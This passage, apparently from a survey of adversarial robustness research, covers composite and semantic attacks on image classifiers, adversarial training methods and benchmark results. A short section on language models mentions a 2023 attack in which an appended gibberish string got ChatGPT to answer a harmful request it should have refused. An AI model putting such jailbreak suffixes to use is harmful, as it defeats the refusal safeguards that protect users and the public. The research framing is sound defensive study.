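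Six types of perturbation can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try for every image. Hsiung and colleagues instead learn the order with gradients. They keep a square table of weights with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each type. At each place, they apply all six perturbations separately and blend the results using that row's weights. The final blend depends smoothly on the weights, so the gradient of the loss shows which weights to raise. After each update, they rescale the table until every row and column sums to 1, then use a standard assignment method to pick one type for each place.

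The actual attack applies the perturbations in the chosen order rather than blending them. An l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network had 10.8% accuracy under all six perturbation types when their order was random and 3.7% when it was learned.

### Training against composite attacks

Generalized adversarial training defends against the composite attack by using it in place of the usual attack on each training image. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks already robust to l_infinity noise. The attack applies its perturbations in the same order to every image in a batch, and that order is either random or learned. The table shows the 2022 results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with composite attacks in a learned order.

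| Training | Unperturbed | l_infinity noise alone | Five semantic types | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0% | 44.2% | 0% |
| l_infinity only | 87.0% | 53.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Generalized, random order | 82.3% | 42.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Generalized, learned order | 82.1% | 46.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Generalized training greatly raised accuracy under the combined attacks but lowered accuracy against noise alone by 6.9 to 10.8 points. The l_infinity-trained network did worse than the ordinary one against the five semantic types, so perturbation types conflict here too. *TaFD* (2026) describes l_p and semantic robustness as conflicting objectives, because l_p attacks mainly alter fine texture while semantic attacks change the image on a large scale.

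The accuracies under six types of perturbation are probably too high, because the composite attack used projected gradient descent for the noise rather than the slower AutoAttack. With noise alone, AutoAttack lowered the last network's accuracy from 46.6% to 41.9%, so it would probably also lower the network's 21.8% accuracy under all six types.

Varying the colors and angles at random during training protects less than generalized training, which gets much of its benefit from searching for the damaging settings. Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to CIFAR-10 images and trained a larger network on them against l_infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 47.5% under the five semantic types of attack and 9.8% under all six types, compared with 66.7% and 21.9% for generalized training.

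On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the types one by one.

| Types in the attack | Ordinary training | Generalized training |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| + l_infinity noise | 0% | 11.8% |

Generalized training shows no advantage against hue changes alone, but an advantage appears as more perturbation types are combined, and it reaches almost 18 points with five. Rankings based on a single norm can also mislead about robustness to combined attacks. For the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the time, the correlation between their ranking under AutoAttack and their rankings under composite attacks was below 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only ten models.

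### How much the combination adds

Low accuracy under a composite attack could come mostly from one strong perturbation. We can check this with the success rates that Hsiung and colleagues report for each type alone. Changing only the hue caused the l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network to misclassify 19.3% of the images it had labeled correctly, compared with 11.7% for brightness, 9.3% for rotation, 8.4% for contrast and 2.6% for saturation.

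The five separate attacks together broke at most 51.3% of these images, and that many only if no image failed under two types. The composite attack broke 75.5%, so at least 24% of the images survived every separate attack but not the composite one. The network's accuracy was 21.3% against the composite attack and at least 42% on the union of the five types.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give a way to judge whether perturbations reinforce each other. If two perturbations act independently, the accuracies multiply, so a classifier with 90% accuracy under one and 80% under the other should have 72% under both. They test this prediction on pairs of perturbations, and where it fails, they train a simple statistical model on the results for one and two perturbations to predict the results for three and four. On five image and language tasks, the predictions of overall robustness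 were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. But these tests apply each perturbation at a fixed severity, so they do not show that the method can predict how often an attacker would succeed by picking the worst settings for each image.

Comparing the survival rate under the combined attack with the product of the survival rates for the five semantic types gives a rough idea of how much the types reinforce each other. If they acted independently, 58% of the images that the l_infinity-trained network labels correctly would survive the combination, but only about 25% did. For the network with generalized training and a learned order, 86% would survive and 81% did. Generalized training therefore seems to remove most of the reinforcement between the types, as well as much of the weakness to each one.

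### Combined perturbations in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent training methods still often treat perturbation types one at a time. For example, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* averages the risk over 21 attacks, each applied separately, so it does not measure the risk from an attacker who combines them.

*StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks on face images that are first semantically edited and then perturbed with l_infinity noise. It adds the noise because some established semantic attacks appear to add faint noise along with the visible edit. This shows most clearly when the attacks are tested against defenses such as JPEG compression, which mainly affects faint noise. Training with the added noise did not reduce robustness to the purely semantic attack that *StyleAT* uses to make its edits.

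In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) try to undo the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Their method searches for a clean image and a set of perturbation settings that together reproduce the attacked image. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate how plausible the clean image is. To handle combinations, the method applies all the perturbation types to the clean image in turn and learns how strongly to apply each.

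They tested it on 512 images of German traffic signs, using blur, a patch covering part of the sign, distortion, and l_infinity noise. For the combined attack, they reduced the strength of each perturbation "to avoid severe semantic shift". The table compares this weakened combination with the separate attacks at full strength.

| Defense | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Noise | All four, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
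| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 12.7% |
| DiffPure, an earlier purification method | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% | 30.0% |
| NAPPure for combined perturbations | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% | 54.5% |

The last method is clearly the best of the three against the combination. But in every row, the reduced combination did less damage than distortion alone, so the 54.5% is weak evidence of how the method would do against all four types at full strength.

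### Whether combined perturbations change the true label

Nan and colleagues reduced the strengths because of a serious objection to composite attacks. Two perturbations can each preserve the true label at full strength but change it when combined. The numbers at the start of this section apply to people as well as to classifiers. If a person can still recognize an object after it loses 3 or 2 units of clarity, but not 4, then applying both perturbations removes 5 units and makes the object unrecognizable.

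Two changes that each leave an object visible can erase it when combined, even within the ranges that Hsiung and colleagues allow. Adding 0.2 to every entry turns all entries above 0.8 white, and multiplying by 1.3 turns all entries above 0.77 white. Doing both in that order turns every entry above 0.57 white. A pale bird with entries around 0.65 against a sky of 0.75 is still visible after either change alone, but disappears after both. The classifier cannot be expected to find the bird, but the image still counts as a failure in the robust accuracy.

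Sometimes a single type of perturbation is enough to change the correct label. For example, the hue range covers the whole color wheel, and ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons, which people tell apart partly by color. In such cases, the range for that one type is too wide, and splitting the budget would not necessarily fix it.

Hsiung and colleagues show examples of their attacked images, but we cannot determine from these how often the true label changes. The 66.6% accuracy under the five semantic types is some evidence that most CIFAR-10 images remain recognizable, because a network would struggle to classify an object that was no longer visible. This evidence is not conclusive, since a network can rely on the background, or keep its old answer after the true label has changed, as the MNIST networks did. Under all six types, the best accuracy was 21.9%, and without human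 labels we cannot tell how many of the misclassified images people could still recognize.

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) applied combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation to 10,000 small photographs. Each type had six levels, including zero, which gives 1,296 settings. For each setting, they recorded both how far a classifier's accuracy fell and how closely the images still resembled the originals. They then discarded any setting if another did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

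Many combinations degraded the images unrealistically. But when similarity was measured between each image and its original, 18 of the 27 retained settings combined at least two types of perturbation. When it was measured between the whole set of perturbed images and the whole set of originals, 23 of 27 did. A mild combination can therefore lower accuracy more than a single perturbation that leaves the images equally close to the originals. However, neither measure is a human judgment, and the two favored different combinations. The settings were also the same for every image, whereas an attacker would adapt them.

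For two l_p balls, this objection mostly doesn't apply to the affine adversary. A composite change is the sum of one change from each ball, which is twice their midpoint. The affine adversary can use the midpoint but not the sum. If the changes that preserve the true label form a convex set that contains both balls, that set also contains every affine change, but it may not contain every composite one.

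The affine measurements from 2019 already show a large loss, so the case against relying on union accuracy does not depend on composite attacks. The MNIST result is open to some doubt, since l_infinity noise of 0.3 can change what people see in a digit. On CIFAR-10, the noise was at most 4/255, half the usual radius, and the union already allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees. Noise this faint is very unlikely to make a slightly rotated photograph look like something else, so changes in the true label can hardly explain the fall from 65.7% to 56.0%.

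## Perturbations that no l_p ball describes

A slight shift or rotation doesn't change the true label, but in every l_p norm it can be larger than a change that turns the object into something else. An image might show a 1 as a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and two wide, on a black background. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. Adding a white bar at the top left, ten pixels long and two thick, changes only 20 pixels but turns the 1 into a 7.

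| Change | True label | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 1 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Added bar | 7 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Usual MNIST radius | | 10 | 2 | 0.3 |

For every p, shifting the 1 changes the image at least as much in l_p norm as adding the bar that turns it into a 7. Every l_p ball around the original 1 that contains the shifted 1 therefore also contains the 7, and a classifier that is robust on the whole ball must label the 7 as a 1. A union of these balls has the same problem, because if it contains the shifted 1, so does one of its member balls, and that ball also contains the 7.

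Other everyday changes to photographs are just as large. Adding 0.2 to every entry of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it and has an l_1 norm of 614 and an l_2 norm of 11.1, while some CIFAR-10 images of different classes are only 65 apart in l_1 and 1.8 in l_2. Fog that mixes 30% white into a picture raises its black entries by 0.3, about ten times the usual l_infinity radius. A mild blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbors changes the pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge by a third. A white patch of five by five pixels on a dark background changes 75 entries by nearly 1 each, even if it covers no part of the object.

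Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested such changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its l_infinity ball. Their attack could change any background pixel that was more than two pixels away from a bright one. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

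### What real attackers have to preserve

These failures matter for security only if real attackers make such changes. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker must preserve and looked for a real system to illustrate each case.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | none found |
| The content of a given input must survive | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
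| The input must look ordinary | entering a building in a disguise that the guards accept |
| The input must carry some payload | spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| None | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A small l_p ball best fits the first row, which has no example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate visible changes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. A less noticeable change would often help the attacker, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one.

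In the last three rows, the attacker also chooses the starting point. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so a ball around a randomly drawn test input does not describe what the spammer can do. More than fifty papers on defenses nevertheless assumed a random starting point and a small l_p change.

An attacker who can choose inputs may not need to perturb them, and can instead submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defense that lowers accuracy on unperturbed images makes this attack easier, so whether the defense is worth having depends on how often attackers perturb inputs. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hsiung and colleagues, l_infinity training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 8.2 points and raised accuracy under l_infinity attacks by 53.5 points. If all errors count equally, the trained network does better only when attackers perturb more than about 13% of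 the inputs. Ian Goodfellow disagreed with counting errors this way, arguing that what matters for security is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and failing to find an example does not prove that none exists. But the cropped and masked phishing pages that NIST describes support their argument.

They accept that nobody has a formula for whether a change preserves an input's content. As a practical substitute, they propose collecting families of transformations that do preserve it, training on some of them, and testing on the families left out.

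### Testing with attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test of this kind in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They attacked image classifiers with six perturbation types that the defenders were not supposed to train on:

- JPEG changes the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores an image.
- Fog covers the image with a computer-generated haze and adjusts its shape.
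- Snow adds flakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays striped noise.
- Elastic bends the image smoothly.
- The sixth is an l_1 attack, so the test is not entirely free of l_p balls.

Each attack uses gradients to search for the most damaging version of its perturbation. This optimization matters because random fog or snow hardly affects a classifier.

A fair comparison needs attacks of similar strength, but fog and bending have no common unit. Kang and colleagues measured an attack's strength by the accuracy a network can reach when trained against it. For each attack, the weakest setting is the largest one at which such a network still comes within three percentage points of ordinary accuracy without an attack. The strongest is the smallest setting that pushes the network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. From this range they picked six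 settings that were roughly as difficult as l_infinity attacks from 1/255 to 32/255.

A network's score against attack A is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy at setting ε_k and ATA is the best accuracy from training against A. For l_infinity, the six ATA values add up to 362.8. A network with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% would score 225/362.8, or 62. Testing at several strengths is necessary because a network trained against l_2 attacks seemed well protected from mild bending but failed under stronger bending.

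The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last two columns are scores on this scale, not accuracies.

| Training attack and radius | Unperturbed accuracy | l_infinity score | Average score over the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l_infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
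| l_infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l_infinity, 8/255, and l_2, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training on an l_p ball clearly helped against attacks outside it, but with l_infinity the benefit peaked at a small radius. When the training radius increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the l_infinity score rose by 17 points while the average over the six attacks fell by almost five. Anyone who tested only with l_infinity attacks would therefore have chosen the network with the lower average.

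Training on l_2 carried over better, raising the score against every attack except fog. At least in this test, training on the union of the l_2 and l_infinity balls took twice as much computation as training on the l_2 ball alone and gained almost nothing, with a best average of 50.9. Both left much room for improvement, because networks trained on one of the attacks scored above 80 against it, and often above 90.

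### Later tests on all of ImageNet

In the 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the suite to 19 attacks, none of them limited by an l_p ball in pixel space. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks at medium strength. The eight are JPEG, Snow, Gabor and Elastic, plus wood-grain rings, colored polygons, uneven pixelation, and a glitch effect that shifts the colors in horizontal bars.

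Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether attacked images kept their true labels, which few tests of combined or semantic attacks have done. Four people labeled each image by choosing from a list. The majority answer was right on 95.4% of the original images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The glitch effect was the exception, at 80.2%. Choosing from a list is easier than naming an object unaided, so these figures may be a little high, but label changes can explain only a small part of the failures below.

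| Network | Unperturbed | l_infinity, 4/255 | Average over eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, l_infinity at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, l_2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, l_infinity at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% |
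| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The three ResNet-50 rows are the cleanest comparison because only the training differs. Training on an l_p ball raised average accuracy from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%, a tiny gain compared with what people can do. The benefit also varies by attack. The l_infinity-trained ViT kept 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack, which resembles faint noise, but only 8.1% under the colored polygons.

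The last two networks had no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 is a newer design, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. ConvNeXt-V2 misclassified every image under the l_infinity attack, yet its average over the eight attacks was higher than that of either robust ResNet-50. So a network can do comparatively well against these attacks without any l_p robustness.

DINOv2's first place is doubtful, however. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced projected gradient descent with stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's l_infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%, while the l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks also rely on projected gradient descent, so a better search might lower the 27.7% too.

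Networks trained to withstand optimized l_p attacks were less accurate than an ordinary network when the changes were random. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran the eight attacks without optimizing them, the ordinary ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy and the two l_p-trained versions had 43.2% and 40.6%. The l_p-trained networks lost fewer points to the random changes, but their accuracy started about 20 points lower. The ordinary network was therefore the better choice for someone who expects random changes, such as bad weather, rather than an attacker.

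### Does training on the union carry over?

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test on CIFAR-10. It included a network that Madaan and colleagues had trained for robustness to a union of l_p balls, using a second network to generate the noise. Their robust network averaged 51.1% accuracy under the eight attacks, compared with 39.8% for an l_infinity-trained network and 7.4% for an ordinary one.

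Other results in the same paper narrow the union's apparent advantage. A network of the same design, trained only on an l_2 ball of radius 1, reached 45.8%. Single-norm networks trained on a set of generated images a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10 reached 51.2% with l_2 and 51.5% with l_infinity, and they were also more accurate on unperturbed images. Adding training data therefore helped against unforeseen attacks as much as adding norms did. A network trained with both l_infinity perturbations and PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, reached 47.4%.

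A network's average accuracy across attacks can hide the attacks on which it fails completely. If an attacker can pick any of the eight ImageNet attacks, a network's accuracy cannot exceed the value in the last column of the table above, which is below 1% for both robust ResNet-50 networks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) examined this worst case more widely by testing 16 defended models, including several trained on unions of l_p balls, against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types included l_p noise, color changes, bending and JPEG changes.

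Their main measure divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model could reach under that attack alone, which they estimate by adversarial training:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_P\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Suppose a model h has 60% accuracy under one attack and 5% under another, while the specialists for those attacks have 80% and 50%. Then h reaches 75% of the specialist's accuracy on the first attack and 10% on the second, so its average score is 42.5 and its worst-case score is 10. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy keeps an attack that no model can withstand from dominating the comparison.

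Dai and colleagues found that defenses had made progress on average, but that each of the 16 models did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. How bad this result is depends on the strongest settings in the test, because any model fails under a strong enough attack. The result still shows that none of these training methods, including those for unions, protected against all nine attack types.

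### Which networks carry robustness over to other changes

The networks in these comparisons differed in design and size as well as in training data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varies such choices systematically. It starts from 40 networks that others had already trained on large datasets and adapts each one to six small image datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs. All the adversarial training uses l_infinity attacks at 4/255.

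The tests cover unperturbed images, l_infinity attacks at 4/255, l_2 attacks at 2, l_1 attacks at 75, and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Only the l_1, l_2 and corruption tests measure robustness to changes not used in training. The corruptions are random, so they are much milder than the optimized snow and JPEG attacks of Kang and colleagues.

The study compares two training losses. Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked image x′. The alternative, called TRADES, trains the network to label the original image x correctly and adds a penalty when its predictions on x and x′ differ:

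$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The best combination was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with about 90 million weights. It had learned from labeled photographs in 22,000 ImageNet classes, without adversarial training, before the researchers adapted it with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the five tests and six datasets. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, came first on all six datasets. Hybrids that combine convolution with a transformer's attention, which relates distant parts of the image, took second and third place overall. The best small network was also a hybrid, with an average of about 53%.

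TRADES beat standard adversarial training overall, and its lead grew with the size of the network. It helped convolutional and hybrid networks most and made little difference to transformers.

Pre-training with attacks helped mainly when the later training was limited. It produced the top three networks when the researchers adapted only the last layer, and again when they trained the whole network for five epochs. When they trained the whole network for 50 epochs, the best adversarially pre-trained network ranked ninth out of 80 combinations. The longer training was worth the extra computation, since the best averages under the two more limited methods were only about 43% and 41%.

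*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measures whether the same combinations do well on every test. For each pair of tests, it takes the absolute correlation between the two rankings of the 80 combinations. The average is 0.80 overall, highest for hybrids (0.87) and lowest for convolutional networks (0.74). Ignoring the sign makes this weaker evidence of agreement, because reversed rankings would also raise the average.

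Hsiung and colleagues found with composite attacks that rankings can agree much less when the other attacks are optimized and go beyond l_p noise. The 2025 study is therefore good evidence about moving from one norm to another and to random corruptions, but it doesn't show which designs would best resist optimized fog or bending.

### The case for keeping l_p balls

Mangal and colleagues argue that l_p robustness is a minimum requirement, that other kinds of robustness build on it, and that nobody can formally define the similarity that l_p distance stands in for.

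Robustness to a small l_p ball is a logical minimum requirement. If every change in the ball preserves the true label, then the set of all label-preserving changes contains the ball, and a classifier that fails on the ball also fails on the larger set. ConvNeXt-V2 withstood some unforeseen attacks but fails this requirement, because anyone able to add faint noise could defeat it on every image. Meeting the requirement is far from sufficient, as the 10% average of the l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 shows. The requirement also matters only where an attacker can control individual pixels. Someone who covers a stop sign with a bag can't do that. If a system faces only such attackers, a defense against faint noise that lowers ordinary accuracy would make it worse.

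The claim that other robustness builds on l_p robustness holds best for the methods. To handle rotations, researchers put the ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues define all their attacks this way:

$$S=\{A(x,\delta):\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}$$

The function A changes the image x, for example by drawing snow on it, and δ holds the settings of the snowflakes. The resulting set of images is not an l_p ball, but researchers can still train against it directly by running projected gradient descent on δ, as in the composite attack.

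The robustness itself carries over only in part, and a larger ball can reduce it, as in the l_infinity results at 16/255 and 32/255. Multi-norm certified training also gave some protection against rotations, but only very small ones. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that l_p robustness makes networks easier to adapt to new tasks. The 2025 study's results support this for short or partial training but not for full training.

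They argue that a certificate needs an exactly defined set, and "looks the same to a person" does not define one. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks, which would make the certificate worthless. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2018, noting that some of the best measures of similar content were themselves neural networks.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write down the complete set of label-preserving changes. It is a weaker reason to prefer l_p balls, because a defender can define rotations of up to ten degrees, or snow with limited brightness, just as exactly. Someone still has to check that those changes preserve the true label, but people can do this on a sample, as they did for the eight ImageNet attacks. An l_p ball needs the same check, and the ball of radius 0.3 on MNIST contains changes that alter the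 true label.

### Language models

Text has no agreed norm that identifies which changes should leave a language model's behavior unchanged. Counting changed words does not work, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding a long string of gibberish after a request leaves its meaning intact. Mangal and colleagues show a 2023 attack in which such a string led ChatGPT to answer a harmful request that its training should have made it refuse. They also cite attacks that reverse a sentiment classifier's answer by replacing words with synonyms. A defender could define a set of allowed synonyms or added strings, but an attacker can also rewrite the whole request. Like the spammer that Gilmer and colleagues describe, this attacker chooses the entire input and only has to keep its payload, so there may be no original input to define a perturbation set around. Robust accuracy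 is also harder to define for a chatbot, because its answers do not come from a fixed list of labels, and someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

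## Perturbation sets built from data, perception or contact with an attacker

We have no formula for how a photograph of a room changes when the lights move, but we can photograph the room under different lights. When defenders cannot write down a perturbation set, they can try to build one from recorded changes like these, from a model of what people notice, or from labeled images of other classes. If they cannot describe the set at all, they can still learn from the attacks.

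### Learning a set from recorded changes

Wong and Kolter start with pairs of images, each an original and a recorded perturbed version of it. From these they train a generator g, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and returns a changed image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can make from codes in a small ball:

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \|z\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

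In the CIFAR-10 perturbation set, gradually changing the code turns fog into blur and then into coarse pixels. The codes lie in an ordinary l_2 ball, so projected gradient descent and randomized smoothing work on them just as they do on pixels.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network takes the original and perturbed images and compresses their difference into a code, and the generator learns to rebuild the perturbed image from the original and the code. A penalty keeps each code close to the one a third network predicts from the original alone. Without this penalty, the codes could be too far apart to fit in a small ball.

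The test described at the start, whether the set contains a point close to each recorded perturbation, is not enough alone, because the set of all possible images would pass it. Wong and Kolter add a second test, which measures how likely the recorded perturbation is when codes are drawn at random. They prove that a well-trained autoencoder does well on both. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average error was 0.005 for the best code and 0.029 for random codes. If these are mean squared differences on the 0-to-1 scale, even the best generated image typically differs from the real one by 0.07 per entry, more than twice the usual l_infinity radius. A classifier could then withstand the whole learned set and still fail on the real corrupted image. Neither test would detect generated images whose true label has changed.

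The CIFAR-10 set came from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at their highest severity. The table gives accuracies for several training methods. The attack radii of 3.9 and 10.2 are the 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes.

| Training | Unperturbed | Recorded corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
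| l_infinity adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Recorded corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The comparison with training on the recorded corruptions is 66.1% to 37.2% at one radius and 55.6% to 17.8% at another. The paper's text compares 66% with 17.8%, but those figures are for different radii. Without an attacker, training on random samples from the set helped as much as adversarial training, even on the three new corruptions. The attack columns favor the last two networks because the generator that produced their training images also produces the attacks.

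For lighting, Wong and Kolter used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained models to label the material at every point of the picture. At the largest attack radius, adversarial training on the learned set reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under the recorded lighting, direct training was better, at 45.2% to 41.7%. Adversarial training is therefore worth the loss of accuracy here only if somebody might choose the lighting to cause errors. The method also needs recorded pairs, so it offers no guarantee against a change that nobody has thought to record.

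### Measuring distance as people see it

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out to cover every change that people cannot see. They approximate visibility with LPIPS, an existing measure that passes two images through an image network and compares the network's internal values:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Here φ(x) collects the values from every layer, rescaled so that neither strong responses nor large layers dominate. The perturbation set contains all images within LPIPS distance ε of the original. Noise, bending and recoloring that are about equally visible have very different l_p norms but similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate ε can cover all three.

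This set is not convex, and finding the nearest point inside it is difficult. The strongest attack by Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty and searches for the image x′ that maximizes

$$L(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

where L measures how wrong the classifier is. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a damaging image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version with no search over λ. The network that measures distance can be a separate one, here an older design called AlexNet, or the classifier itself.

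To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the images were the same. Across seven attacks, each at three strengths, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. This correlation uses averages for each attack and strength, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly.

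The next table compares training methods. Union accuracy here covers l_infinity, l_2, a bending attack and a recoloring attack, plus JPEG on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Training | Unperturbed | Union accuracy | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | l_infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | l_2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, classifier's own distance | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
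| CIFAR-10 | "max" over the four attacks | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, classifier's own distance | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet-100, perceptual training more than doubled the best union accuracy without training on any of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, it matched "max", which had trained on all four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did even better under attack but lost 12 points on unperturbed images.

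The perceptual set already includes most of the images these attacks produce, so the attacks were less unfamiliar than they sound. Patches stuck onto a picture are mostly outside this set because people can see them, even though they rarely change what the picture shows. The last column shows that the networks are far from robust on the set they were trained for. The results of perceptual training are better evidence that LPIPS supplies useful training attacks than that a network can withstand every invisible change.

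### When the distance is the target

The earlier objection applies to LPIPS, because an attacker might fool the network it uses to judge similarity. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues cite several attacks on perceptual distances and conclude that all such distances built from neural networks are vulnerable.

Mistakes in the distance can make the set too large or too small. The set can include an image that shows a different object because the network's internal values barely change, and a classifier that is robust on the set must then give that image the old label. If the internal values change a lot for an image that looks the same, the set leaves it out, and an attacker can use it even against a classifier that is robust on the set. When the distance is computed from the classifier being trained, the set also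 changes every time training adjusts the weights. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in testing by using the fixed AlexNet distance for every classifier.

Their human study addresses part of the objection, because it included images from attacks that searched within the LPIPS limit, and the correlation held for those too. But those attacks searched for classifier errors. The study did not include an attack on the distance itself, which would search for the most visible change that LPIPS fails to register. Retraining is unlikely to remove every such mistake, since a distance that always agreed with the true labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

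### Measuring movement toward another class

Muthukumar and colleagues measure how far a change moves an image toward another class, whether or not anyone can see the change. They call a direction unsafe at x if a large enough step along it changes the true label. Let U\*(x) be the set of unsafe directions, each a vector u of length 1, and let g\*(x,u) be the distance one can travel along u before the label changes. The projected displacement of a change δ is

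$$d^*_{PD}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\in U^*(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g^*(x,u)}$$

The inner product ⟨δ,u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in direction u. The formula divides this distance by the distance to the other class and takes the largest of these fractions. The paper calls the result the threat of the change. A perturbation set contains all changes whose threat is at most some threshold, such as 1.

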